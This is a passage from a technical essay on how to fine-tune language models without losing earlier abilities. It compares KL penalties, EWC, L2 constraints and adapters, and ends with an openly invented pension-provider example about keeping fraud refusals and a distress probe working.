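With λ = 0.1, the best q is about 0.69 if p is one in a million, and 0.37 if p is one in a trillion. With forward KL, the best q is close to 1 / (1 + λ), or 0.91, for any very small p. A fully correct answer would be less likely if it needed several new tokens in a row, but the model should still have learned something. Training may have stopped too early, or the code may have weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula does. A smaller coefficient might therefore have let the model learn the task.

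A more realistic test used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Scores rose from 0 to 41.6 per cent with plain fine-tuning and to 44.6 with the KL penalty. Five plain runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the advantage is probably more than noise, though it too comes from one run. The answers were passages from a text in the prompt, so the reference model may already have given them a fair probability, whereas new operators require answers to which it gave almost none.

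The strength of the penalty also matters when the task is easy for the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent without a KL penalty and to 87.7 with a coefficient of 0.1. It reached only 78.3 with a coefficient of 0.3, and with a coefficient of 1 it fell to 61.3, below the model's accuracy before this training.

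Kaczér and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, meaning the usefulness a model loses because of a safety measure, and cite Lin and colleagues (2024) for the idea. By 2022, researchers were already using the term for abilities that models lost during RLHF. A provider who adds a penalty to every customer's fine-tuning job would make the resulting models less useful even for customers whose data was harmless.

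### EWC and output matching in games

The clearest comparison of EWC with penalties on outputs comes from *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which studied game-playing agents and simulated robots. The agents already knew how to handle a late part of a task but had to learn or improve an early part. At first during fine-tuning, an agent sees only the early part, and by the time it reaches the late part, it has forgotten what to do there.

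Wołczyk and colleagues compared EWC with two penalties that both use KL(π0 || π). Behavioural cloning averages the KL over situations stored from the original training, while kickstarting averages it over situations the agent currently encounters.

| Environment | Best method | Result with EWC |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | kickstarting, then cloning | improved at first, then declined |
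| Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game | cloning | learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off lower |
| Robot arm with four tasks in a row | cloning | better than plain fine-tuning, worse than cloning |

In NetHack, kickstarting raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. The agent had learned by imitating an expert program on the whole game, so its original behaviour was reasonable to copy in any situation. Kickstarting failed completely in the other two environments because it made the agent copy its original behaviour even in early situations it had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning did not constrain the agent in those situations, and the robot completed all four tasks in 80 per cent of attempts.

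When applied to suitable situations, output matching was therefore the best method and beat EWC in all three environments, but it was useless when applied to unsuitable ones. For a language model, this suggests measuring KL on prompts where the old behaviour should stay, and applying little or no penalty on prompts where it should change. The ranking may not carry over exactly, because the agents were much smaller than language models and the goal was a high score on the new task.

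### A procedure for choosing

The developer should begin by listing what must survive fine-tuning, with each item specific enough to test. For example, "refuses requests to impersonate an account holder" is testable, but "general ability" is too vague. The list should include skills from recent post-training, because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the more a skill had improved between the base and chat versions of a model, the more fine-tuning tended to damage it, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.98 in four models.

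The next step is to pick the constraint that measures each item most directly.

| What must survive | Constraint to try | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to kinds of prompt the developer can list | KL on those prompts | every other kind of prompt |
| The reference model's less common answers, such as warnings | forward KL on answers from the reference model | answers too rare to appear in the sample |
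| Sensible output under an imperfect reward | reverse KL on the new model's answers | errors the reference model also makes |
| An old skill, when running the reference model is too costly | EWC, with Fisher entries from old-task prompts | large or coordinated weight changes |
| Behaviour on prompts nobody can list | L2-to-initialisation or a low-rank adapter | short moves with large effects |
| A probe or steering direction | a penalty on activations at that layer | other layers and other prompts |

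The developer should consider improving the training data before using any of these constraints. Training on fresh answers from the model itself, or mixing in a small share of examples of the old behaviour, may make a strong penalty unnecessary.

A sweep should then cover several coefficients, each about three times the last, from one that has no visible effect to one that clearly harms the new task. Without both ends, a result like the one for LDIFS can't be interpreted. The sweep should also include plain fine-tuning at lower learning rates, and at least the best settings should be run with more than one seed.

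Runs are comparable only when they perform equally well on the new task. A practical approach is to plot new-task performance against performance on each old ability, draw a curve through each method's best runs, and compare the curves at the lowest acceptable new-task performance. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with such curves, using only runs within two points of the best trade-off.

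The chosen model still has to pass tests on kinds of prompt that were not used to compute the penalty, because the average KL can be small even when the outputs change a lot on a few prompts. Tests with too few prompts can miss rare failures. Even if 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on prompts of that kind could be about 0.1 per cent. If anyone relies on the model's internals, the unchanged probe and relearning speed also need checking.

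### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A pension provider wants an 8-billion-parameter chat model to draft replies to customers' letters, and has 6,000 old letters with good replies. The model must keep refusing to help people impersonate account holders. The provider also uses a probe at layer 20 to detect signs of distress and pass those letters to staff. An outside supplier maintains the probe and can't retrain it for each new model.

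The provider trains a rank-32 adapter with a forward KL penalty on 2,000 prompts in English and German, including attempts at fraud, using answers from the reference model. It does not apply the penalty to the customer letters, because it wants their style to change. It holds out French prompts as a test. Staff must find at least 78 per cent of the drafts acceptable.

| Run | Drafts accepted | Fraud refused, English and German | Fraud refused, French | Probe accuracy |
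|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41% | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| No penalty | 84% | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| No penalty, lower learning rate | 80% | 90% | 88% | 81% |
| KL 0.03 | 83% | 94% | 84% | 76% |
| KL 0.1 | 81% | 97% | 87% | 79% |
| KL 0.3 | 73% | 98% | 92% | 86% |
| KL 0.1 with weak L2 | 80% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Among the KL-only runs, the one with a coefficient of 0.3 preserves the most but falls short of the required 78 per cent. At about 80 per cent, KL with a coefficient of 0.1 protects refusals in English and German, which the penalty measured, better than a lower learning rate does. The two are about equal in French, and the probe works slightly worse with KL.

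The provider now has a reason to combine KL with a weight constraint, because two of its requirements lie outside the prompts and outputs that KL covers. It adds a weak L2 penalty on the full update BA, then raises the L2 coefficient, keeping the KL coefficient fixed, until the share of accepted drafts starts to fall. In this invented case, the penalty lowers that share by one point and improves the results on French refusals by seven points and on the probe by eleven. A real run might show no such benefit, particularly if the nearest solution in weight space is broadly harmful, as in Soligo and colleagues' work.

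The provider could address both problems more directly by adding French prompts to the KL penalty and penalising changes in activations at layer 20. If it could retrain the probe, it might not need to protect the old one. The L2 penalty is worth keeping mainly for languages and situations that nobody has listed.

Because the French results influenced the choice, they no longer count as an independent test. The provider runs a last check on Polish letters and long email exchanges, which played no part in training or selection. If refusals fail there, it adds similar prompts to the training data, trains again and finds new material for the next final check.
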